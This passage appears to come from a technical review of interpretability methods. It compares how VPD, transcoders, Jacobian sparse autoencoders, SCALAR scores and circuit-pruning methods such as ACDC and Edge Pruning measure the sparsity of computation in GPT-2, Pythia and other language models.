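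But the training objective may explain it. VPD learns to preserve the model's final output, which is close to what the comparison measures, while the transcoders learned to reproduce each layer's output. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is arguably unfair to transcoders. In an appendix, they train PLTs and CLTs to minimise the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, as VPD does.

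When several layers are replaced with transcoders, each transcoder can receive either the clean residual stream from the original model or the altered one, which includes errors from earlier replacements. A third option is to replace only one layer at a time. The researchers trained PLTs in all three ways and tested every decomposition under all three conditions. The figures below are increases in loss, in nats.

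| Decomposition | Tested as trained | Tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| PLTs trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 (with earlier errors) |
| PLTs trained with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 (on clean inputs) |
| PLTs trained one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 (all four layers replaced) |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 under all three conditions | |

VPD's advantage on the sparsity–loss frontier does not survive this change. With 16 active latents per layer, PLTs trained and tested on clean inputs raised the loss by about 0.23 nats, compared with 0.42 for VPD. (VPD's rises here are larger than the 0.23 nats for masking all 24 matrices, so the two sets of figures probably come from different test settings and should not be combined.)

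VPD is still the more stable method. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that PLTs trained with earlier errors learn to compensate for those errors, so they no longer approximate the original MLP layers. If they did, clean inputs would make the approximation easier. This convincingly explains the large losses in the right-hand column. However, VPD had an advantage in this test because its training masked random subsets of subcomponents in random subsets of matrices, which created conditions similar to the test's. A transcoder trained on a mixture of clean and altered inputs would have been a closer comparison.

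The transcoders had lower losses, but those trained on the model's output scored worse than VPD's subcomponents on an intruder test. In this test, a language model sees several passages on which a part is active and one on which it is not, and has to pick out the odd one. High scores suggest that the part responds to something coherent. VPD's subcomponents scored about the same as transcoders with the usual training, provided that the researchers ignored causal importances below 0.1. Bushnaq and colleagues' LessWrong announcement of the work, *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, describes the overall comparison with transcoders as only "somewhat" favourable, which seems about right.

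### Transcoders as parameter decompositions

Transcoders and parameter decompositions have more in common than their different counts suggest. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, write the output of a decomposed weight matrix as

ŷ = sum over components c of g_c (v_c · x) u_c

where x is the matrix's input, v_c is the direction that component c reads, u_c is the direction it writes, and g_c says whether it is active. VPD has this form. So does a transcoder for a single matrix, if v_c is a row of its encoder, u_c is the matching row of its decoder, and g_c is 1 when the latent is active and 0 otherwise. In a transcoder, the same vector v_c decides both whether a component is active and how strongly.

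Activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD) uses a sparse encoder, much like that of a sparse autoencoder, to find features in the residual stream. Each feature switches one component on or off, so the component's reading direction can differ from the direction that detects the feature.

The equivalence is limited because VPD trains its subcomponents to add up to the original matrix, while a transcoder's components don't have to. When Cao and colleagues added a loss that pushed the transcoder's components toward that sum, its intruder score fell on all three of their models, from 0.60 to 0.36 on one of them.

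They decomposed an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix in Gemma-2-2B and an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. The last two are open models with about two and eight billion parameters. The target L0 was 32 for every method. The table gives intruder scores, where guessing would score 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
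| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD with a loss on the matrix's own output | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Decompositions with the same target L0 thus range from fairly coherent to no better than chance. Cao and colleagues also deleted the components with the strongest estimated effect on a chosen SAE feature and measured how concentrated the resulting change was on that feature. Compared with deleting randomly chosen components on Qwen-3-8B, the change was 6.7 times as concentrated for ASPD, 2.5 times for the transcoder and 0.9 times for VPD.

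These results come from one sparsity level and do not show how well each decomposition preserves the model's predictions, so they do not form a trade-off curve. They still cast doubt on whether VPD's results on a four-layer model carry over to larger models. However, Cao and colleagues ran VPD with their own settings and on single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole model at once.

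Plain VPD was also held less strictly to the target of 32. Cao and colleagues found that its sparsity penalty often left far too many or far too few components active. For the versions with the extra loss, they adjusted the penalty during training whenever L0 was more than about 15 per cent away from the target, but they left plain VPD unadjusted to stay close to the published method. Adding the adjustment to plain VPD slightly lowered its intruder score on GPT-2 small (to 0.34) and Qwen-3-8B (to 0.20), so the lack of adjustment does not explain VPD's poor results.

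L0 also leaves out the computation used to select the active components. In a transcoder, this selection depends on a single vector at one layer and one token. VPD's importance network is itself a transformer that takes the activations of every layer as input, and Cao and colleagues note that it also has access to later tokens. This extra information may help VPD reach a given loss with fewer active components, and none of the three counts above includes it.

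The count also depends on whether components that always switch on together are counted separately. In their largest decomposition, Cao and colleagues applied ASPD to all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, with 32 active components in each, for a total of 2,304 per token. But three matrices in each layer share one encoder and the other three share another, so components with the same index switch on and off together. Counting each group of three once gives 768, which is closer to the number of separate things a reader has to interpret.

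### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary can lower L0 without revealing anything new about the network. Suppose a transcoder has one latent for commas and another for dates, both active on the comma in "June 5, 2019". A larger transcoder might have a single latent for commas in dates. L0 on that token would fall from 2 to 1 even though the network has not changed. Researchers call this feature splitting. In the extreme case, a transcoder could be a lookup table with a separate latent for every token in its training data. It would have an L0 of 1 and a perfect reconstruction.

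One way to correct for this is to count the bits needed to identify the active parts. Naming one latent out of 4,096 takes 12 bits, and naming one out of 32,768 takes 15. If L0 falls from 32 to 28 when the dictionary grows from 4,096 latents to 32,768, the list of active latents still gets longer, from 384 bits to 420. Bushnaq and colleagues use a measure of this kind when they group subcomponents that tend to be active together.

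VPD runs with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents all ended with 6,500 to 7,000 alive, at about the same sparsity and loss. This is good evidence that VPD does not split features merely because more subcomponents are available. In PLTs and CLTs, by contrast, nearly all the latents were alive at both dictionary sizes.

Their second test is less convincing. They looked for parts of a small decomposition that had more than one close match in a larger one, counting a match as close if the writing directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. They found multiple close matches for 57.0 per cent of latents in the smaller PLT and 2.7 per cent of subcomponents in the smallest VPD run. But VPD's writing directions vary a great deal between runs, even when only the random seed differs. Across such runs, the best match for a subcomponent had an average similarity of 0.48,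 compared with 0.81 for latents in PLTs with the usual training. Many subcomponents may therefore have had no close match, which would also make multiple matches rare.

VPD should resist splitting because subcomponents with g = 0 can take any mask between 0 and 1. Suppose it replaced one subcomponent with ten near-copies, each important in a different context. Switching on only the relevant copy would give the right output, but the masks could also switch on the other nine, making the output about ten times too large. SPD had appeared to split features when its sparsity penalty was stronger, but according to *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, the cause was a mathematical error that allowed negative causal importances.

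The opposite problem is that one subcomponent may do several jobs. Suppose eight small circuits are each used on 100 tokens, no two of them on the same token, and a single subcomponent can contain all eight. L0 is the same whether they are merged or kept separate, because one subcomponent is active on each of the 800 tokens either way. Bushnaq and colleagues add a loss that depends on how often each subcomponent is active. If every g is 0 or 1, a subcomponent that is active n times in a batch adds n × log₂(1 + n) to this loss, before averaging over tokens. The merged subcomponent adds about 7,700, and the eight separate ones add about 5,300 in total. This may not fully solve the problem, as the researchers saw signs that some subcomponents still did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input pointed along or against the direction they read.

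### Parts that are always active

Average L0 equals the sum of all components' activation frequencies, so one latent that is active on every token adds the same amount to it as 1,000 latents that are each active on one token in 1,000.

The four-layer model has two subcomponents of the first type, both in its second attention layer. One is in the matrix that produces queries and is active on 96.7 per cent of tokens. The other is in the matrix that produces keys, which are compared with the queries to determine how strongly tokens attend to one another, and is active on 99.8 per cent. Together they account for about a tenth of the layer's L0, although the layer has 848 live subcomponents.

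These subcomponents together make tokens attend to the tokens just before them, so they are not an error in the decomposition. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any of the others the researchers tested in the query matrix had little effect. A reader needs to understand this behaviour only once, but L0 counts the subcomponents again for every token, so it overstates how much there is to explain about each input.

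Always-active parts can also make a decomposition look simpler than it is. A decomposition into ten latents that are all active on every token has an L0 of 10, which looks very sparse. But it doesn't separate what the network does on different inputs, because the same latents are active on all of them and only their strengths vary. One of the VPD researchers, replying to a comment on the LessWrong post, writes that the method would struggle to tell apart many circuits in the same layer if they were all active on every token. A single always-active subcomponent might then combine several of them.

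An average L0 is therefore more informative alongside the distribution of activity across components. Removing very active components before scoring a decomposition can hide the problem. Cao and colleagues measured overlap only among components active on between 0.005 and 0.1 per cent of tokens. For GPT-2 small, with 24,576 components and an L0 of 32, the average component is active on 0.13 per cent of tokens, so this rule excludes even components of average activity.

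### Interactions between active parts

L0 counts only nodes, so it leaves out much of what happens in attention. The score that determines how much one token attends to another is a sum over pairs of a query subcomponent at the first token and a key subcomponent at the second. Each pair can have a different strength in each attention head. The second attention layer of the four-layer model has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, so each of its six heads has 720 possible pairs.

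MLP layers have a similar problem. Several active subcomponents can feed the same neuron, whose nonlinearity makes the effect of each depend on the others. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that a short list of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation. They know of no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and regard finding one as an open problem.

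## Measuring connections between features

Active latents are easy to count because the encoder sets most latents to exactly zero, but connections between latents are rarely exactly zero. In an ordinary pair of SAEs around an MLP layer, an active output latent is usually at least slightly sensitive to many input latents, so the number of edges depends on how strong an effect must be to count. Some researchers measure the strength of each connection and count the strong ones. Others remove connections and see how much the predictions change, or train the latents so that most connections are exactly zero.

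### The Jacobian of one layer

Farnik and colleagues train one SAE on the inputs of an MLP layer and another on its outputs. Both use TopK, a rule that keeps the k largest latents at each token and sets the rest to zero. The function from input latents to output latents, f_s, has four steps:

1. Keep the k active input latents.
2. Decode them into an approximation of the MLP's input.
3. Run the original MLP on that approximation.
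4. Encode the result into k active output latents.

The first step makes the derivative with respect to every inactive latent exactly zero. It leaves the values unchanged, since only k latents were active anyway.

The Jacobian of f_s has one entry for each pair of latents:

J_ij = ∂(output latent i) / ∂(input latent j)

If J_ij is 0.3, raising input latent j by 0.1 raises output latent i by about 0.03. If J_ij is close to zero, a small change in the input latent has almost no effect, and Farnik and colleagues treat the edge as absent. They train both SAEs together with the loss

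loss = MSE(x) + MSE(y) + (λ/k²) × sum of |J_ij|

where x and y are the MLP's input and output. The last sum is the L1 norm of the Jacobian, or its L1 mass. At most k × k entries can be nonzero, so dividing by k² turns the sum into the average size of those entries. With k = 32 there are up to 1,024 of them, and if their absolute values add up to 20.48, the penalty is 0.02λ. Setting λ to zero gives two ordinary SAEs.

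For a batch of 1,000 tokens, the full Jacobian of two SAEs with 32,000 latents each would have about a trillion entries. Farnik and colleagues therefore compute only the k × k block between active latents, for which they derived a formula:

J_active = (E W₂) D (W₁ C)

C contains the directions that the active input latents write, and E contains the directions that the active output latents read. W₁ and W₂ are the MLP's weight matrices, and D is a diagonal matrix containing the slope of each neuron's activation function at the current input. Each entry of J is therefore a sum over neurons. Suppose an input latent drives one neuron with strength 0.5, the neuron's slope is 1, and the neuron drives an output latent with strength 0.4. That path adds 0.2 to the entry for this pair of latents. If a path through another neuron adds −0.2, the entry is zero even though both paths exist.

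Training a pair of Jacobian SAEs on Pythia-70m took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary SAE, which Farnik and colleagues describe as about double the training time. Two ordinary SAEs would presumably take about 66 minutes, so the Jacobian term itself adds little. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026), which uses a similar penalty on dependencies between variables, cites the result as if the penalty itself doubled training time.

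The formula covers MLPs like those in GPT-2. Most recent language models use gated MLPs, which need a modified version.

### Sparsity and reconstruction quality

The main experiments use layer 15 of Pythia-410m, with k = 32 and 64 times as many latents as residual stream dimensions. The penalty makes Jacobian entries small but not exactly zero, so nearly all 1,024 entries would count as nonzero under L0. Farnik and colleagues instead report the share of entries whose absolute value exceeds a threshold such as 0.01, averaged over 10 million tokens. This share was much lower for Jacobian SAEs than for ordinary ones.

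The typical size of a Jacobian entry varies between models, so the same threshold is stricter in some than in others. For each pair of latents that were active together at least once in 10,000 documents, the researchers calculated the average absolute value of the Jacobian entry. In the layer they studied in each model, the median over pairs was 0.0087 for Pythia-70m, 0.0045 for Pythia-160m and 0.0007 for Pythia-410m. A threshold of 0.01 is just above the median in the smallest model and about 15 times the median in the largest. Such a threshold can be used to compare two SAEs trained on the same layer, but not to determine which model's computation is sparser.

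In Pythia-410m, the largest entry shown in the paper is about 0.4, nearly 600 times the median. It connects two latents that are both active just before the "'t" in words like "didn't". In another strong pair, both latents are active on the word "non-". These pairs look more like single features passing through the layer than like several features combining into a new one. Farnik and colleagues found the strongest pairs generally interpretable, but they consider interpreting them properly a subtle problem and leave it to later work.

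Raising λ, the weight on the Jacobian sparsity penalty, makes the Jacobian sparser but can make the SAEs worse. With a small λ, the SAEs performed about as well as ordinary ones. With λ above 1, every measure of quality got worse. On Pythia-410m, the best compromise was near 0.5, where the Jacobian was much sparser and the model's predictions were only slightly worse. On Pythia-70m, it was near 1. These values were chosen from the trade-off curve, and a researcher who cared more about reconstruction would choose a lower λ.

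Nearly all the damage occurred in the output SAE. The trade-off curve partly hides this because its quality score averages the scores of the two SAEs, each tested separately. If the input SAE stays at 0.98 while the output SAE falls from 0.98 to 0.90, the average falls only to 0.94.

The paper doesn't explain why the output SAE degrades more. One possible reason is that training keeps every decoder direction at length 1 and the MLP's weights are fixed, so the output encoder E is the only factor in the Jacobian formula whose overall scale can shrink. Smaller encoder weights reduce every entry of the Jacobian, but they also make the output latents too weak to reconstruct the MLP's output.

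Making the Jacobian sparser did not noticeably make individual latents harder to interpret. Jacobian and ordinary SAEs scored similarly on a test in which a language model uses an explanation of a latent to predict whether the latent is active on highlighted tokens.

### Mass, thresholds and scale

L1 mass falls when there are fewer edges, but also when the edges get weaker. The table compares four small Jacobians, each with two input latents and two output latents. The L2 norm in the last column is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

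| Jacobian | Edges | L1 mass | Entries above 0.2 | (L1 norm)² / (L2 norm)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A × 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 4 |
| B: rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B with its first row × 10 | 2 | 22 | 2 | 1.2 |

A and B have the same mass, although A has twice as many edges. Multiplying A by 0.1 reduces its mass to 0.4 without removing any edges, but a threshold of 0.2 now excludes them all.

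The ratio in the last column avoids both problems. For A it is 4²/4 = 4, and for B it is 4²/8 = 2. Multiplying a matrix by c multiplies the numerator and denominator by c², so the ratio stays the same. If n entries have the same size and the rest are zero, the ratio is n, which makes it a kind of effective number of edges.

L1 mass can still work as a training penalty if something else limits how much the entries shrink. For example, if A and B must have the same L2 norm, B shrinks by a factor of √2 and its mass falls to 2.8, while A's remains 4. In a Jacobian SAE, the reconstruction losses discourage shrinking, though the damage to the output SAE suggests that they don't prevent it entirely.

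Farnik and colleagues address this problem in their appendices. They show example Jacobians after dividing each by its L1 or L2 norm, so that a difference in overall size can't explain the contrast. They also compare several norms of the form

L_p norm = (sum of |J_ij|^p)^(1/p)

As p rises, the Lp norm of the Jacobian depends more on the largest entries, and L∞ is the largest absolute value. If the penalty only shrank the Jacobian, all the norms would fall by the same proportion. If it made the Jacobian sparser, L1 and L2 would fall, while L4 and higher norms would stay about the same. In Pythia-70m, the Jacobian became slightly smaller, but most of the change was in the lower norms. This is good evidence that the penalty does more than rescale the entries, but it doesn't provide a corrected edge count.

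The forum post announcing the work, *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, notes that shrinking can distort thresholded counts. It suggests first dividing by a norm that depends mainly on the largest entries, but says this has its own problems. If one of four equal edges becomes ten times stronger, dividing by the largest entry reduces the other three from 1 to 0.1, so they may fall below the threshold even though their actual strengths haven't changed.

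A commenter on the post proposed scale-free measures, including the ratio of the L1 and L2 norms, which don't change when the whole matrix is rescaled. The commenter then pointed out a weakness, which is that rescaling a single latent still changes them. If the activations along one output feature's direction become ten times larger and the researchers retrain the SAEs, the row of the Jacobian for that feature also becomes ten times larger. The last matrix in the table shows this case, where the ratio falls from 2 to 1.2 even though both edges remain.

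The post's author replied that the L2 norm depends too much on the many ordinary entries and too little on the largest ones, and preferred L4 or L∞. No norm determines how much the weak entries should count. If one entry is 10 and a hundred are 0.1, the matrix has 101 edges but an effective number of about 4, even though the weak entries add up to half the total.

### Trained and random networks

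Farnik and colleagues also trained SAEs on a transformer whose weights they had reset to random values. A good measure of learned computation should give different results for the trained and randomized networks. A smaller share of Jacobian entries exceeded each threshold in the trained network, with both ordinary and Jacobian SAEs. The penalty also produced a larger relative improvement in sparsity in the trained network.

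The same commenter objected that training might simply make the MLP's outputs smaller. The Jacobian would then shrink by the same factor, and fewer entries would exceed the threshold even if the structure of the computation hadn't changed. The comparison of norms doesn't rule this out, because it shows the effect of the penalty, not the difference between trained and random networks. The post's author agreed that more data on this would be useful. The control is only weak evidence that networks learn sparse computation until someone repeats it with a scale-free measure.

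### Small changes and large ones

A Jacobian entry is a derivative, so it describes only the effect of a very small change. An output latent might not respond when an input latent falls from 2.5 to 2.4, but might switch off when the input latent falls to 1.5. The Jacobian entry at 2.5 would be zero, even though the output latent depends on the input latent.

To see how often this happens, Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from active input latents, whose median value was 2.5, and compared the change in each output latent with the Jacobian's prediction. The size of the change was almost exactly as predicted for 97.7 per cent of 10 million pairs. They also plotted single output latents against single input latents, holding the other inputs fixed. Of 10,000 such plots, 88 per cent were straight lines, 10 per cent were flat at zero up to a threshold and straight above it, and 2 per cent had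 some other shape.

They accept that a sparse Jacobian doesn't guarantee a sparse graph, even though a sparse graph always has a sparse Jacobian. They argue that the Jacobian is still a good approximation when most relationships are linear, because the slope of a straight line at any point describes the whole relationship.

The 97.7 per cent is less reassuring than it seems, because most of the predictions are easy. In a sparse Jacobian, most entries are close to zero and most changes have almost no effect. The failures are mainly missed edges, where the derivative is close to zero but the output latent changes a lot. Usually the input latent was just above a threshold, and subtracting 1 switched the output latent off. In Pythia-70m, 2.1 per cent of pairs were missed edges, or about 22 of the 1,024 pairs at each token. If a thresholded count found 50 edges per token, missing another 22 would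 be a serious error.

These tests also change one latent at a time, so they can't detect interactions. Suppose an output latent equals a × b, where a and b are input latents. It is linear in each input when the other is fixed, so it would pass the test. But its derivative with respect to a is b, so the Jacobian shows almost no edge from a when b is 0.01 and a strong edge when b rises to 2.

### Removing connections

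A more direct test is to remove weak connections and measure the effect on the model's predictions. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) turns this test into a score for any pair of SAEs placed at two points in a model.

One way to measure the trade-off between sparsity and faithfulness is to rank the connections between the latents of two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by integrated gradients and keep only the n strongest. Integrated gradients averages the derivative over a range of input values instead of taking it at a single point. Each downstream latent is calculated by setting every upstream latent that is no longer connected to it to zero and running the part of the model between the two SAEs. The final predictions are compared with the original model's using KL divergence, and the process is repeated for many values of n. The absolute score is the area under the curve of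 KL divergence against n, and the relative score is this area divided by the total number of possible connections. Lower is better for both.

Suppose the KL divergence is 2.0 with no connections, 0.5 with 100 and 0.1 with all 1,000. The area under straight lines joining these points is 125 + 270 = 395, and the relative score is 0.395. The last 0.1 remains because the SAEs don't reconstruct the activations perfectly. It accounts for 100 of the 395, so the score depends on reconstruction quality as well as sparsity.

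Now suppose the researchers add latents that are never active, which raises the number of possible connections to 4,000. The divergence stays at 0.1 along the extra part of the curve, so the area grows to 695. But the relative score falls to about 0.17, an improvement of more than half that comes only from the inactive latents.

Fillingham and colleagues tested ordinary TopK SAEs and Jacobian SAEs on a four-layer transformer with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. The Jacobian SAEs' total score across the MLP layers was only 8.5 per cent better than that of the ordinary ones, even though the researchers had tuned λ to improve this score. Their scores were 24.5 and 9.6 per cent better in the two middle layers and 14 per cent worse in the last. In the first layer their score was about seven times as high, probably because of poor tuning, but scores there were too low to affect the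 total much.

An improvement of 8.5 per cent is modest compared with the large drop in the share of strong Jacobian entries on Pythia. The models are very different, which may explain some of the gap. The measures also differ, because the Jacobian penalty allows each token its own small set of edges, whereas the SCALAR score uses one fixed set that has to cover all inputs.

The paper also introduces Staircase SAEs, in which each layer's SAE can reuse the latents of earlier layers. A feature that persists in the residual stream can then keep the same latent, whereas ordinary SAEs might represent it with several different latents in the next layer. But the dictionaries and the number of possible connections grow with depth. The table compares Staircase SAEs with ordinary TopK SAEs across whole transformer blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. The second column follows from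 the sizes of the dictionaries.

| Block | Possible connections, compared with TopK | Absolute score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 times as many | 7% lower | 53% lower |
| Second | 6 times | 65% higher | 73% lower |
| Third | 12 times | 107% higher | 83% lower |
| Fourth | 20 times | 126% higher | 89% lower |

In the fourth block, the area under the curve is 2.26 times as large for the Staircase SAEs. The relative score divides this area by the number of possible connections, which is 20 times as large for the Staircase SAEs, so it improves by 89 per cent. The whole improvement in the last three blocks therefore comes from the larger denominator. Over the four blocks together, the relative score improved by 63 per cent while the absolute score got 29 per cent worse.

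Staircase SAEs did better across MLP layers with their residual connections. The total absolute score improved by 19 per cent, although only the first of the four layers improved. On GPT-2 small, Fillingham and colleagues report that the relative score improved by 38.7 per cent. If the number of possible connections at least doubled, as it did in the toy model, the absolute score would be at least 23 per cent worse.

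The researchers acknowledge that inactive latents can improve the relative score and that the absolute score can favour small dictionaries with dense connections. But the absolute score seems more relevant to someone reading the graph, because unused connections don't make the used ones easier to follow.

The method is also slow, because each downstream latent with its own set of connections needs a separate pass through part of the model. Scoring one pair of SAEs in the toy model at 35 values of n, with 50 prompts, took about 100 minutes on a desktop or laptop computer.

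### Exact connection counts

A connection that is exactly zero needs no threshold. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, by jacobcd52, describes a preliminary experiment on Pythia-70m that trained latents to have few connections across the whole model, using CLTs for the MLP layers and SAEs for the attention layers' outputs. The zeros are in the connections between these latents, not in Pythia's weights.

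Each connection has a fixed strength, called a virtual weight, which in the simplest case is the same dot product as for transcoder edges. Each virtual weight also has a learned mask of 0 or 1. Suppose three earlier latents connect to a later one, with activations of 2, 3 and 1, virtual weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and masks of 1, 1 and 0. The later latent receives 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4. Because the third latent's mask is 0, it cannot directly affect the later latent, however active it becomes.

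Training runs the latents both with and without the masks. One loss term pushes the masks toward 0, and others penalise reconstruction errors. Another term keeps the masked version close to the unmasked one, which reads the original model's activations directly. Without this term, the masked version might learn to produce the right activations by a different mechanism.

The measure of sparsity is C, the median number of incoming connections per live latent. A latent is live if it activates at least once in about a million tokens. jacobcd52 varied the penalty on the masks to obtain a curve of C against the fraction of variance unexplained. This fraction fell as C rose, but stayed high.

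Part of this error does not come from sparse connections, because ordinary SAEs and CLTs trained for the same time also reconstructed the activations poorly. The post therefore subtracts their error to get an excess error. If the ordinary version leaves 30 per cent of the variance unexplained and the sparse version leaves 45 per cent, the excess is 15 percentage points. This isolates the error that the new method adds, but the sparse version in this example still describes the model poorly, because it leaves 45 per cent of the variance unexplained.

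The excess error levelled off above zero as C grew. Even with every mask set to 1, each layer receives its input from earlier reconstructions, so errors build up through the network. The excess therefore includes error from running the latents as a nearly independent model as well as error from removing connections. Measuring the excess in the same setup with every mask set to 1 would separate the two.

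C also leaves out some of each latent's inputs, so a latent with five connections has more than five inputs. Every latent still receives the unmasked 512-entry vector at the start of the residual stream. The original model also supplies the attention patterns and the scaling factors in its normalisation layers, so the graph doesn't show how the model computes them.

Dead latents, which are never active, make both C and the reconstruction error harder to interpret. Many latents died in the ordinary baseline, and even more in the masked version. If fewer than 512 of a dictionary's 4,096 latents (12.5 per cent) were live, it had fewer live latents than the residual stream has entries. C ignores dead latents, but losing them increases the reconstruction error. A better training method could therefore change the whole curve without changing how sparse the model's own computation is.

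Exact masks are a stricter form of sparsity than the Jacobian penalty, because a masked connection is absent on every input, whereas the strong edges of a Jacobian SAE can change from token to token. A commenter on the post described an unfinished project closer to the Jacobian approach. One version penalised each derivative multiplied by the input latent's activation. If the input latent's scale doubles, its activation doubles and the derivative halves, so the product stays the same, but it would still change with the output latent's scale. The commenter gave up partly because the project needed too much computation.

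Exact masks also scale poorly, because every pair of dictionaries needs a mask for each pair of latents between them. Two dictionaries of 4,096 latents each need about 17 million masks, and two of 32,000 need about a billion. The post suggests learning masks for only about 1,000 candidate connections per latent, chosen from pairs of latents that tend to be active together.

Feature splitting is a more basic problem for C. In the run with C near 100, one latent that is active on capitalised words after "of" has 169 incoming connections. Most of these come from latents that seem to be active on "of" in different contexts. If there had been a single latent for "of", one connection could have replaced most of them.

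Splitting can therefore lower L0 while raising C, because a later latent needs more connections over all inputs. Counting Jacobian entries at each token would not show this increase, because only a few of the "of" latents are likely to be active at once.

One remedy is to group similar latents by hand and treat each group as a single node. This would lower C without retraining, but the result would depend on how broadly the researcher defines the groups. According to the post, interpretability would probably improve clearly only below about 20 connections per latent, and the latents in the run with C near 100 probably don't give much more insight than ordinary SAEs with their largest virtual weights.

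## Circuit size for one task after pruning

Researchers who study how an ordinary trained model does one task often use the model's own attention heads and MLP layers as nodes. They start with all the edges and remove them until faithfulness falls too far. The number of edges left is the circuit's size, but it depends on how the researchers defined the full graph, ranked the edges and chose when to stop.

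### From the full graph to an edge count

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the graph, the task, the score and the altered prompts that supply replacement values.
2. Estimate how much each edge matters, or train a mask that switches edges on and off.
3. Remove the edges that matter least.
4. Record how many edges are left and how faithful the circuit is.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer. Adding the token input and the final output gives 158 nodes. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts a head's query, key and value as separate inputs, so an earlier node has three edges to every later head. The permitted connections total 32,491 edges.

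ACDC (Conmy et al., 2023) works backwards from the output and tests one edge at a time. It has to run the model for every edge, and the order of testing can affect the result. On the Greater-Than task, where the model reads a sentence like "The war lasted from 1812 to 18" and should supply a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges. Edge Pruning (Bhaskar et al., 2024) gives every edge a mask between 0 and 1 and trains all the masks together, with a penalty on the number of edges kept. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that Edge Pruning's GPT-2 circuits had less than half as many edges as equally faithful circuits from earlier methods.

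Gradient methods need much less computation. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of ablating an edge by multiplying the change in the edge's value by the slope of the task score. If an edge carries 2 on the original prompt and 5 on the altered one, and the score falls by 0.1 for each unit of increase, the estimated effect is −0.3. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge. But the slope at one point can be zero even when a large change would matter, so EAP-IG uses integrated gradients. EAP-IG had the best average results in Mueller and colleagues' MIB benchmark, and researchers still use EAP-IG as a baseline.

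These scores are only estimates, and on one task EAP's scores explained about 27 per cent of the variance in the effects measured by ablating the edges. Keeping the highest-scoring edges can also leave disconnected fragments. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that on their copying task in the larger Pythia models, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99 per cent. MIB instead builds each circuit backwards from the output, adding high-scoring edges that lead into nodes already chosen, which may partly explain why EAP-IG does better on MIB.

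### Choosing where to stop

Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 ACDC thresholds between 0.01 and 0.000001, each about 2.5 times the next. They plotted the fraction of edges kept against KL divergence and chose one threshold for each model from the Pareto frontier. The number of edges kept, shown in the table, can be calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Edges in full graph | Threshold | Fraction kept | Edges kept | KL divergence |
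|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 0.00158 | 32.9% | about 440 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 0.00063 | 12.2% | about 1,400 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 0.00025 | 4.3% | about 3,500 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 0.00158 | 9.4% | about 940 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 0.00063 | 2.6% | about 2,100 | 0.50 |

Pythia-70m keeps the largest fraction of its edges but the smallest number. Pythia-1b keeps a larger fraction than Pythia-410m but only about a quarter as many edges, because it has fewer layers and heads despite having more parameters. The circuits also differ in faithfulness, so neither column can be used to rank the models by how simply they do the task.

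The number of edges in the full graph depends on how each head's inputs are counted. Pythia-160m has 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 small, but its graph has about a third as many edges. The Pythia figures match a graph in which each head has a single input. With separate query, key and value inputs, Pythia-160m would have about 32,300 edges. A circuit of 1,000 edges is therefore 3 per cent of the GPT-2 graph but 9 per cent of the Pythia-160m graph.

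A Pareto frontier rules out poor thresholds, but it doesn't determine which of the others to use. Moving to the next threshold up or down changed the circuits' size by a factor of about two to three, so the Pythia-1.4b circuit could easily have had around 1,000 or 4,000 edges. These moves hardly changed the study's main conclusions, which concern how well circuits work on other groups of words.

The edges also vary between runs. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated each extraction with new words of similar frequency. In Pythia-1.4b, two such circuits shared an average of 38.5 per cent of their combined edges, or about 56 per cent of each circuit's edges if the circuits were the same size. Keeping only the edges selected in most runs raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

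### Edges, nodes and disconnected parts

A circuit with few edges can still use most of the model's nodes. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan et al., 2025) compares edge-pruning methods with its own method, which trains masks on whole layers, heads and neurons. The table gives results for indirect object identification (IOI), the GPT-2 task about John, Mary and the flowers.

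| Method | Edges removed | Heads removed | MLP layers removed | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 96.7% | 19.4% | 0% | 2.45 | 0% |
| Edge Pruning | 94.8% | 43.1% | 0% | 0.17 | 95.2% |
| Node pruning | 93.7% | 76.4% | 50% | 0.47 | 95.8% |

EAP removed the most edges, but its circuit never gave the right answer, so its size matters little. Edge Pruning and node pruning had similar accuracy. Edge Pruning kept slightly fewer edges, but more than twice as many heads and twice as many MLP layers. It also had a much lower KL divergence, so node pruning reached its smaller node count partly by sacrificing faithfulness.

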